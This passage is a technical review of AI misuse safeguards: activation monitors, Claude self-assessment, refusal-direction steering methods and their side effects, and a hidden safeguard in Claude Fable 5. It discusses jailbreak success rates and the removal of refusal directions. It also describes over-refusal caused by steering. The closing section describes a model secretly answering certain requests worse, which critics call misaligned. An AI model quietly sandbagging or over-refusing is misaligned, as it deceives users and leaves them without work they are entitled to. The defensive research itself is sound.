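Anthropic nevertheless uses tools of this general kind in its production monitors. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that such tools are becoming the basis of these monitors. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It is mainly concerned with misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by the user. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.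 A monitor that reads only the written reasoning may therefore miss more, which gives operators more reason to monitor activations.

### Asking the model to judge its own conversation

Anthropic's self-assessment uses the protected model as the detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's answers. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

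The keys and values of the whole conversation are still in the KV cache, so the model only has to process the new instruction and write a few more tokens. A separate text classifier would have to read the conversation from the beginning. The model's output is text, but it produces that text by attending to the internal state it built up while answering.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both systems missed. A 1% false positive rate would be too high for blocking conversations, but it may be manageable for choosing which ones to review, especially since each flag comes with a priority and an explanation.

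According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the system adds less than 2% to computation. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers learning at once which prompts fail, which lets them keep changing them. Anthropic therefore runs the system in the background, groups the flags by organisation every night, and passes accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. In one case, the flags revealed that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

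Another possible weakness is that the model classifies the conversation with the attack still in its context. If a jailbreak has led the model to treat a request as legitimate, the model may do so again when it reviews its own answer, whereas an external classifier with different weights may not.

Self-assessment should improve as models do, and the reported results fit this. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. It also reports that Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud cases after the researchers removed all examples of fraud from its training data. A linear probe is much less able to work out an unfamiliar kind of harm because it applies the same fixed weights to every conversation.

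An API customer can imitate the method by sending a finished conversation back with a question added at the end, and the provider's cache can keep the price down. But the customer's version may be less accurate, because Anthropic trained Claude specifically for this task, first on assessments written by a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning.

### How much activations add to the text

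In principle, activations contain nothing that a person with the text and the model's weights could not work out, because running the text through the model again gives essentially the same activations. A probe is useful because the protected model has already interpreted the text, and that model is often much larger than one an operator could afford to use as a classifier. If a user writes in a cipher, for instance, a small text classifier may be unable to decode it, while the activations of a model that can decode it may reflect what the message means. Kramár and colleagues cite 2025 work by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

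Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that probes and text classifiers detect different things. They ranked the red-team exchanges by each detector's score and compared the rankings. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. So the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the activations, because a weighted sum and a language model also process their inputs differently.

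A more direct test would compare the same monitor with and without information from the activations. Parrack and colleagues (2025) did this for deception in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, comparing a monitor that read only the text with one that also received the probe's score for each token. The improvement, which they call the black-to-white performance boost, was weak but encouraging for existing probes. Deception is harder to detect than most misuse, since the text of a lie may look the same as the text of an honest answer. The result therefore doesn't show how much a probe would add to a good classifier of harmful requests, but it is a reason not to assume that access to activations brings a large gain.

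For many operators, efficiency is a stronger reason to use a probe than any extra information it provides. A probe can check every token of every conversation with almost no extra compute, which even a small text classifier cannot do.

### What happens after the probe fires

A probe reads activations but doesn't change them. Its score goes to the same software that would handle a text classifier's score, and the operator can take the same actions in response. Some systems use the score to switch on steering, a separate step that changes the activations. Without that step, a student whose harmless biology question sets off the probe gets the same refusal, or the same answer from a weaker model, as if a text classifier had flagged the question.

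## Changing activations to make a model refuse

Steering changes the protected model's activations as it answers, so the model writes the refusal itself and no other software has to block or replace the text. An operator needs a direction in activation space that leads to refusal, a steering strength, and a rule for when to steer. The direction is fairly easy to find. Much of the later work has gone into the rule, because a model constantly steered towards refusal refuses almost everything.

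### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the method that later work builds on. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, which chat models usually refuse, and 128 harmless ones, which they usually answer. At a given layer and token, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

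r = average on refused prompts − average on answered prompts

Suppose an activation vector has only three numbers, and the two averages are (4, 5, 2) and (1, 1, 2). Then r = (3, 4, 0). Dividing r by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the refusal direction, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its third number is 0 because the two averages have the same third number.

The subtraction gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token between the user's instruction and the answer. For each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least. Adding the chosen vector made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing the activations' component along it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones. This is stronger evidence than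 a probe's accuracy, because a probe can detect a difference that the model never uses.

Later research kept the method but suggested that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each produce refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. A guardrail that tests for harmfulness could therefore catch some requests that a test for refusal would miss.

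In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining an incomplete question. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, but the wording of the refusals changed. One direction made the model stress that it isn't human, while others made it talk about illegality or give professional disclaimers.

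*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model cannot know the answer to. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person and of a real private person, with an answerable version of each. The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained on safety refusals was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety cases, where guessing would give 50%. The reasons for refusing separated clearly only in the last layers.

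Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then selects a reason. If so, steering along a general refusal direction may also make the model say "I don't know" more often. Their steering test fits this, since steering along either direction generally increased refusals of both kinds of answerable prompt, though much more in Llama than in Gemma.

### Adding, removing and capping

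Take the activation vector h = (1, 3, 2). Its component along the refusal direction is

r̂ · h = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3

**Adding** a direction moves the vector by a chosen strength α, whatever the vector was before:

h′ = h + α r̂

With α = 5, the new activation is (1, 3, 2) + (3, 4, 0) = (4, 7, 2), and its component along the refusal direction rises from 3 to 8.

**Removing** a component subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the vector contains:

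h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

This gives (1, 3, 2) − (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6, 2), whose component along the direction is 0. Researchers use this operation to test whether a direction matters. It is unsuitable for a safeguard meant to produce refusals because it makes the model less likely to refuse.

**Capping** moves the vector only if its component is on the wrong side of a limit τ. For a lower limit, the formula is

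h′ = h − min(r̂ · h − τ, 0) r̂

With τ = 4, the component is 1 too low, so the result is (1, 3, 2) + (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.6, 3.8, 2), whose component is 4. A vector with a component of 4 or more does not change. Replacing "min" with "max" turns the floor into a ceiling. A ceiling of 2 would change (1, 3, 2) to (0.4, 2.2, 2).

### Why constant steering refuses harmless requests

Adding r to the average activation for answered prompts gives (1, 1, 2) + (3, 4, 0) = (4, 5, 2), which is the average for refused prompts. Later layers then receive what they would normally receive after a harmful request. The same r is added whatever the user asks. When Arditi and colleagues steered Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

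Lowering the strength doesn't solve the problem. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together as the strength increases. They chose test prompts so that each model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones before its activations were changed. At the strength they report for Gemma 2 9B, the model refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever of the 11 directions they used. A useful safeguard therefore has to change activations in a way that depends on the request.

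### Steering only when a condition holds

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, do this with a second vector, c, which represents the kind of prompt to act on. Their method, CAST, is the standard example of conditional steering:

h′ = h + f α v

Here v is a refusal vector. The switch f is 1 if the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c, passes a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. If c = (0, 0, 1) and h = (1, 3, 2), the projection is (0, 0, 2) and the similarity is 2/√14, about 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 would switch steering on. The software checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition is met, the software adds v at the chosen layers for every token of the answer.

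To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired them with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They set c to the direction along which the activations of the two groups varied most. They then searched for the best layer, threshold and side of the threshold to count as harmful. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the software checks layer 7 and steers if the similarity is below 0.048. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for another model, Zephyr, so an operator cannot copy a threshold from one model to another.

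The tests covered seven models, using 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3% of the harmful prompts and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Constant steering raised these figures to 98.0% and 91.8%, while CAST raised them to 83.3% and 2.4%. With CAST, the seven models refused 70% to 91% of harmful prompts and 2% to 7% of harmless ones.

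Operators can also combine conditions, for example to refuse any prompt that contains hate speech or asks for legal advice. Reversing a comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which would suit a health assistant. This works better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest. For instance, restricting a model to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal opinions.

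The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, which made the test easier than real use. CAST did much worse on mathematics. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that CAST cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 74.6% to 0.4%. The condition had classified many maths problems as harmful. Including maths problems in the training set when choosing the threshold would probably help, but the operator would have to anticipate every such subject.

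CAST's condition can also fail to trigger when it should. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that this happens often, which limited how much CAST reduced toxic text, especially in a small Gemma model. Stronger steering doesn't help in these cases, because the software never applies it.

### A matrix that barely changes harmless activations

AlphaSteer, from Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, has no switch. It computes a different push for each activation vector by multiplying the vector by a learned matrix Δ:

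h′ = h + λ Δ h

The matrix should turn harmless activations into vectors close to zero and harmful ones into the refusal vector r. In a new example with three numbers, the third number is always 0 for harmless prompts but not for harmful ones. A suitable matrix has the rows (0, 0, 1.5), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), so its output depends only on the third number. It turns the harmless vector (1, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 0) and the harmful vector (1, 3, 2) into (3, 4, 0), which is r from before.

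Real activations don't leave a coordinate empty like this, but they have thousands of dimensions, and harmless activations have almost no component along some directions. Sheng and colleagues find these directions from a sample of harmless prompts and allow Δ to respond only to them. The directions along which harmless activations have no component at all make up the null space. They also include directions that are nearly empty, so the change to harmless activations is small rather than zero. They then fit Δ on harmful activations by least squares, which has a formula for the best solution, so they don't have to retrain the model.

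The experiments ran seven kinds of jailbreak on three open models, applying each jailbreak to harmful questions from a set of 100. They also used four harmless tests: safe questions that sound dangerous, general instructions, and two sets of maths problems. The comparison included circuit breakers, which train a model's weights to disrupt harmful answers. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of jailbreaks stopped and the second is the average score on the harmless tests.

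| Safeguard | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48 / 67 | 21 / 78 | 25 / 64 |
| Constant steering | 100 / 29 | 100 / 20 | 99 / 2 |
| CAST | 81 / 30 | 67 / 30 | 73 / 25 |
| Circuit breakers | 84 / 44 | 87 / 34 | 70 / 58 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 / 67 | 97 / 76 | 98 / 62 |

AlphaSteer stops nearly as many jailbreaks as constant steering and lowers scores on the harmless tasks by at most two points. It did worst on requests in cipher, stopping 63% of them on Llama. CAST's low averages come largely from scoring zero on both maths sets in all three models, so they are weaker evidence of its effect on ordinary conversation.

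Sheng and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and a specialist in one of those methods might have got better results from it. AlphaSteer's protection of harmless prompts also depends on which harmless prompts were sampled. If a new kind of harmless request has activations that extend along a direction where the sampled activations had almost no component, the matrix will shift those activations too. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or much larger models.

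### A one-sided gate for images and video

Most research on refusal directions uses text. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested whether a direction computed from text would also work on images and video, for which harmful training examples are harder to collect. It did, but the models' activations for both safe and harmful images generally had a large component along the refusal direction. At one layer of Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

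Their method, MARS, first subtracts the average activation for randomly coloured images, which removes most of what images have in common. It then applies a one-sided gate to the centred vector h_c:

s = max(0, r̂ · h_c) r̂

If the component is negative, s is zero and the software changes nothing. If it is positive, the software pushes the activations towards refusal by the distance between h_c and the nearer of the two group averages. Suppose h_c is (1, 3, 2) and the nearer average is 2 away. The component is 3, so the push is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The size of the component cancels out of the push, so the gate depends only on whether the component is positive.

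D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to describe safe and unsafe images, and measured the models' general ability with MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. Each cell shows the result without MARS, then with it.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
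| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

D'Incà and colleagues describe the over-refusal on Qwen3.5 as modest, but the model lost a quarter of its correct answers on MMMU, which would rule MARS out for most products built on Qwen3.5. The same model refused almost no safe images, so a single test on harmless inputs can miss over-refusal. Results on video varied even more. On a set of video jailbreaks, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL.

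When D'Incà and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in three models, centring and the choice of layer did more than the gate to protect harmless use. Removing the gate hardly changed refusals and lowered scores on a harder version of MMMU by half a point to two points. Without centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. Steering at every layer instead of one chosen layer halved InternVL's score on the harder MMMU.

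### From a refusal to a constructive alternative

A steered refusal is often a single stock sentence. Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to produce a refusal followed by a reason and a safe alternative, similar to the partial answers that OpenAI trains its models to give. ALTSTEER uses two vectors. The refusal vector is the difference between the model's activations for harmful prompts it refused and for harmful prompts it answered. Both sets of prompts are harmful, so the vector should represent refusing rather than a harmful subject. The alternative vector is the difference between activations for refusals with an explanation and for bare refusals, minus any component along the refusal vector.

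For each prompt, the software averages the cosine similarity with the refusal vector over all layers, and steers if the average is above zero. The strengths then change with each token *i* of the answer, up to a maximum length T of 512 tokens:

refusal strength = a (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b (1 + √(i/T))

For Llama 3.1 8B, Kwon and colleagues set a to 1.5 and b to 1.0. At token 128, the square root is 0.5, so the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. The answer should therefore begin as a refusal and turn into advice.

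On four sets of harmful prompts, the share of Llama's answers that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. Performance on harmless prompts hardly changed. The GSM8K score went from 74.6% to 74.3%, and the compliance rate on safe questions that sound dangerous stayed at 93.6%. But the share of alternatives that contained harmful content also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because many more answers offered an alternative, the share of all answers with a harmful alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. That is a large increase in harmful content in exchange for politer refusals, and an operator would want another check on the output.

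ALTSTEER also didn't make Llama refuse more often. On AdvBench, one of the four sets, refusals fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. In Qwen2.5 7B, which already explained most of its refusals, safe alternatives fell from 84.3% to 83.1%. ALTSTEER therefore suits a model that refuses reliably but curtly. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting the answer afterwards may give better results if the operator can accommodate a second run.

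### Capping drift from the assistant persona

Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), used a different direction. The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activations when it answers as its usual self and when it plays other roles. Many jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would help with anything. Activation capping puts a floor under the component along this axis, so the model can't drift too far from its usual persona. Activations above the floor stay the same, which makes capping gentler than adding a vector to every activation.

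The floor was the 25th percentile of the components in a large collection of answers, roughly the ordinary assistant's level. Capping one layer was not enough, and the best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 role-play jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

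Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded in 65% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, so about a quarter to a third would still succeed after a 60% reduction. Steering can make a model's answers safer without making it refuse. When Lu and colleagues added the Assistant direction to the activations instead of capping them, the models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was asked, in the role of an eco-extremist, how to disrupt businesses, it suggested a boycott rather than vandalism.

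The floor does not carry over between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary activations lay below the English floor, so applying that floor would change even harmless answers. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how much worse those answers would become.

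The English direction worked better across languages than its floor did. Yoo and colleagues tried a role-play jailbreak in nine languages, with and without steering towards the assistant. At the strongest setting they report, steering reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own direction instead of the English one changed the result by about two percentage points at weaker settings. An operator with users in many languages may therefore be able to use one direction for all of them, but needs a separate floor for each language.

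### Building the change into the weights

A developer can also train the model so that its own weights change the activations, instead of intervening on every request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) does this with a training method that redirects the activations for harmful content in an unrelated direction, so that the model can't continue a harmful answer even if it has already begun one. The paper compares this method with a probe that detects the same activations and stops the answer. The activations often become much larger after a circuit breaker takes effect, which makes its effect visible.

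A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) defeated them every time in tests that assumed access to the model's internals, and concluded that the original claims of robustness may be too strong. In Sheng and colleagues' comparison, circuit breakers stopped 70% to 87% of jailbreaks but considerably lowered scores on harmless tasks, above all on Qwen, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96% to 17%. That drop may reflect how Sheng and colleagues trained that version as much as the method itself. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) aims for selective refusal by editing only a restricted part of the weights.

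A change in the weights needs no special code when the model runs, and it stays in copies that other people download, at least until they train the model further. But it applies to every request, and the developer must produce new weights to adjust it. An operator can change the strength of steering with a single number, or turn it off for a verified customer. Neither approach is clearly safer. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, at least half of jailbreak attempts succeeded against each approach after harmless further training.

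### What steering requires in operation

Steering needs code inside the serving software, the program that runs the model, because steering changes activations between layers. Serving software usually processes many users' requests together, so conditional steering has to change the activations for only some of them. With CAST, the software also has to store the decision made about the prompt until the answer ends. If it reuses cached keys and values between requests, it must keep steered and unsteered caches separate, since steering alters the keys and values of later layers.

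Changing activations takes little computation. Llama 3.1 8B has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, so adding a vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token. Multiplying by AlphaSteer's matrix takes about 2 × 4,096² = 34 million operations per layer, or 0.2% of the roughly 16 billion the model uses per token. At two bytes per number, the matrix also needs about 34 megabytes of memory for each layer where the operator applies it.

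Choosing the settings takes more effort because they differ greatly between models. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 with a strength of 100, Llama 3 8B at layer 16 with 2.5, and Qwen 7B at layer 14 with 15. Part of the difference comes from the scale of each model's activations. Joad and colleagues looked for the smallest strength that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a limit. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a similar compromise, in which the chosen strength gives the most refusals on a validation set without damaging the content of answers too much.

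Any update to the weights can change the directions, so the operator has to compute them again and repeat the search for layers, strengths and thresholds. This can be quick, since Joad and colleagues computed a direction from only 32 prompts of each kind, and Lee and colleagues say most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat. Testing takes longer, because a test on ordinary English prompts would have missed the failures on maths, on Qwen3.5 and in other languages. An external text classifier also needs new tests after an update, but it keeps working in the meantime, whereas an old steering vector may push the new model in the wrong direction.

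## Checking what steering costs and who can see it

Steering changes activations that later layers use for every task, so it can damage abilities unrelated to refusal. Before release, an operator should run the same tests with steering off and on, using the strength users will get.

| Check | What to test | Why it needs its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless prompts | Ordinary traffic, plus harmless questions that sound dangerous | Tests of ability contain few questions that a cautious model would refuse |
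| General ability | Maths, facts and code with known answers | A model can give wrong answers without refusing anything |
| Fluency | Full-length answers, rated by people or a judge model | A multiple-choice test cannot detect garbled or repetitive prose |
| Long conversations | Harmless and hostile conversations of many turns | Many benchmarks stop after one answer |
| Other safety behaviour | Every safety test that the unsteered model passed | Refusing more requests of one kind does not guarantee safety with another |

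When steering is conditional, the operator should also run the ability tests with it forced on for every prompt. Suppose the condition wrongly triggers on 2% of harmless prompts, and steering cuts accuracy on those from 80% to 35%. Average accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, which is easy to mistake for noise, but the users who sent those prompts get much less accurate answers.

### What one refusal feature did to Phi-3 Mini

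O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran most of these checks on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned set. Theirs used 32 features at a time from a set of 24,576. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, so that an operator can turn up refusal without changing anything else.

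To find a refusal feature, the researchers gave the model a single harmful request and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They then clamped candidate features, holding each at a fixed high value whatever the text, and measured refusals on 250 test questions. They chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect.

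The table compares the model unsteered, with a system prompt that asks it to consider safety, and with the feature clamped at two strengths. Wild Guard is a set of harmful and harmless prompts, some written in the style of jailbreaks. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

| | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
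| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

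At strength 10, the model refused 32 points more of the harmful prompts and 35 points more of the harmless ones. That would be a terrible tradeoff in real traffic. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were harmful, steering would stop about 32 more of them and refuse about 34,600 more harmless ones. The number of extra harmless prompts refused would probably be lower in practice, because Wild Guard's harmless prompts look more suspicious than most of what people type. Raising the strength to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by another five points and halved the maths score.

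The system prompt made almost the same trade-off on Wild Guard, raising refusals of harmful prompts by 11 points and of harmless ones by 12, but it barely changed performance on knowledge and maths. It did best of the four against the multi-turn attacks but worst on XSTest. Steering made those attacks less successful on four of five topics at the lower strength and on all five at the higher. Steering can also weaken safety elsewhere, since another method that O'Brien and colleagues tested made the model refuse more single harmful prompts but left it more vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation.

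The loss of ability is the most worrying result for anyone who plans to steer constantly. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the ability tests, so the scores fell because the answers were wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the steered model was much more likely to pick option C. A user would have received a confident wrong answer with no sign that a safeguard had caused it.

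Refusal itself does not seem to cause the drop in scores. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead, the scores could fall even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A short test on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern as Phi-3, with refusals of harmful prompts rising from 59.8% to 80.0% and the maths score falling from 78.9% to 60.7%.

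These 2024 results come from small models, and the side effects have turned out to be partly avoidable. O'Brien and colleagues suggested steering only on prompts where a classifier is uncertain. AlphaSteer later avoided most of the loss on harmless tasks. But MARS badly damaged general ability in one model and barely affected it in four others, so an operator still can't infer the side effects on one model from those on another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies how to predict the damage before anyone applies the steering.

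### Whether a prompt would do the job

If a sentence in the prompt works as well as steering, an operator has little reason to accept any of these costs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two directly on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the models bring each one into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

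score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent answer that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. This is a sensible way to score a guardrail too, because a refusal in broken English or a fluent answer to the wrong question is useless.

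Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text, measured by AUC (guessing scores 0.5).

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
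| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly scored highest, about four times as high as the difference between averages, the method Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. Prompting also improved with size, from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while ReFT-r1 did slightly worse on the larger one. Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no reason to expect steering to catch up by itself.

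The detection column matters to anyone considering steering with a good probe, because the probe's direction was among the best for detecting a concept but almost useless for producing one. Stronger steering did not solve this. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method, each increase in strength made the models worse at following instructions.

Sparse autoencoders have done better in later work. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated them, because results depend heavily on which feature the researcher picks and how it is labelled. Using a supervised procedure for choosing and labelling features, Jørgensen and Hansen came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. In Wu and colleagues' own comparison, though, LoRA was well behind prompting.

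I would not take AxBench as proof that a guardrail should rely on prompts, however.

The benchmark did not include attempts to override the prompt, as jailbreaks do, and Wu and colleagues list jailbreaks among prompting's weaknesses. Its concepts were mostly topics rather than refusals, and answers stopped at 128 tokens, so it also provides little evidence about long conversations. It does justify an easy extra test. Anyone who proposes steering should run a well-written system prompt through the same checks and show what steering adds.

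### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. It covered requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Flagged cybersecurity and biology requests went visibly to a weaker model, but Fable 5 would answer flagged AI development requests itself, only less well.

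The original wording survives in quotations, the longest from the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, as LoRA does. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand. It did not specify which method it would use on which request, so nobody outside the company can attribute a particular bad answer to steering.

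Anthropic had different reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, the company explains that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that ban does little to stop the people most willing to break it.

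The reason for the secrecy came out in a later statement, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

The disclosure was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and critics found it within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports the objection of Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Other critics feared that academics could no longer trust their benchmark results or do AI research in the public interest. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability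 limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, whose complaint was about power. He objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds that the safeguard plausibly contradicted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude's training was meant to produce that behaviour, but software around the model then pushed Claude away from it.

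Late on 10 June, Anthropic gave in and said that flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. The company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers. On 11 June it replaced the description in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. The new policy settled the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's. Willison wrote that dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better.

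The revised card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. Anthropic says the version it launched caused no increase in apparent distress, but Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos*, doubts that the company's measurements were good enough to establish this. Either way, the prototypes show that an intervention meant to weaken one skill can disrupt reasoning more generally.

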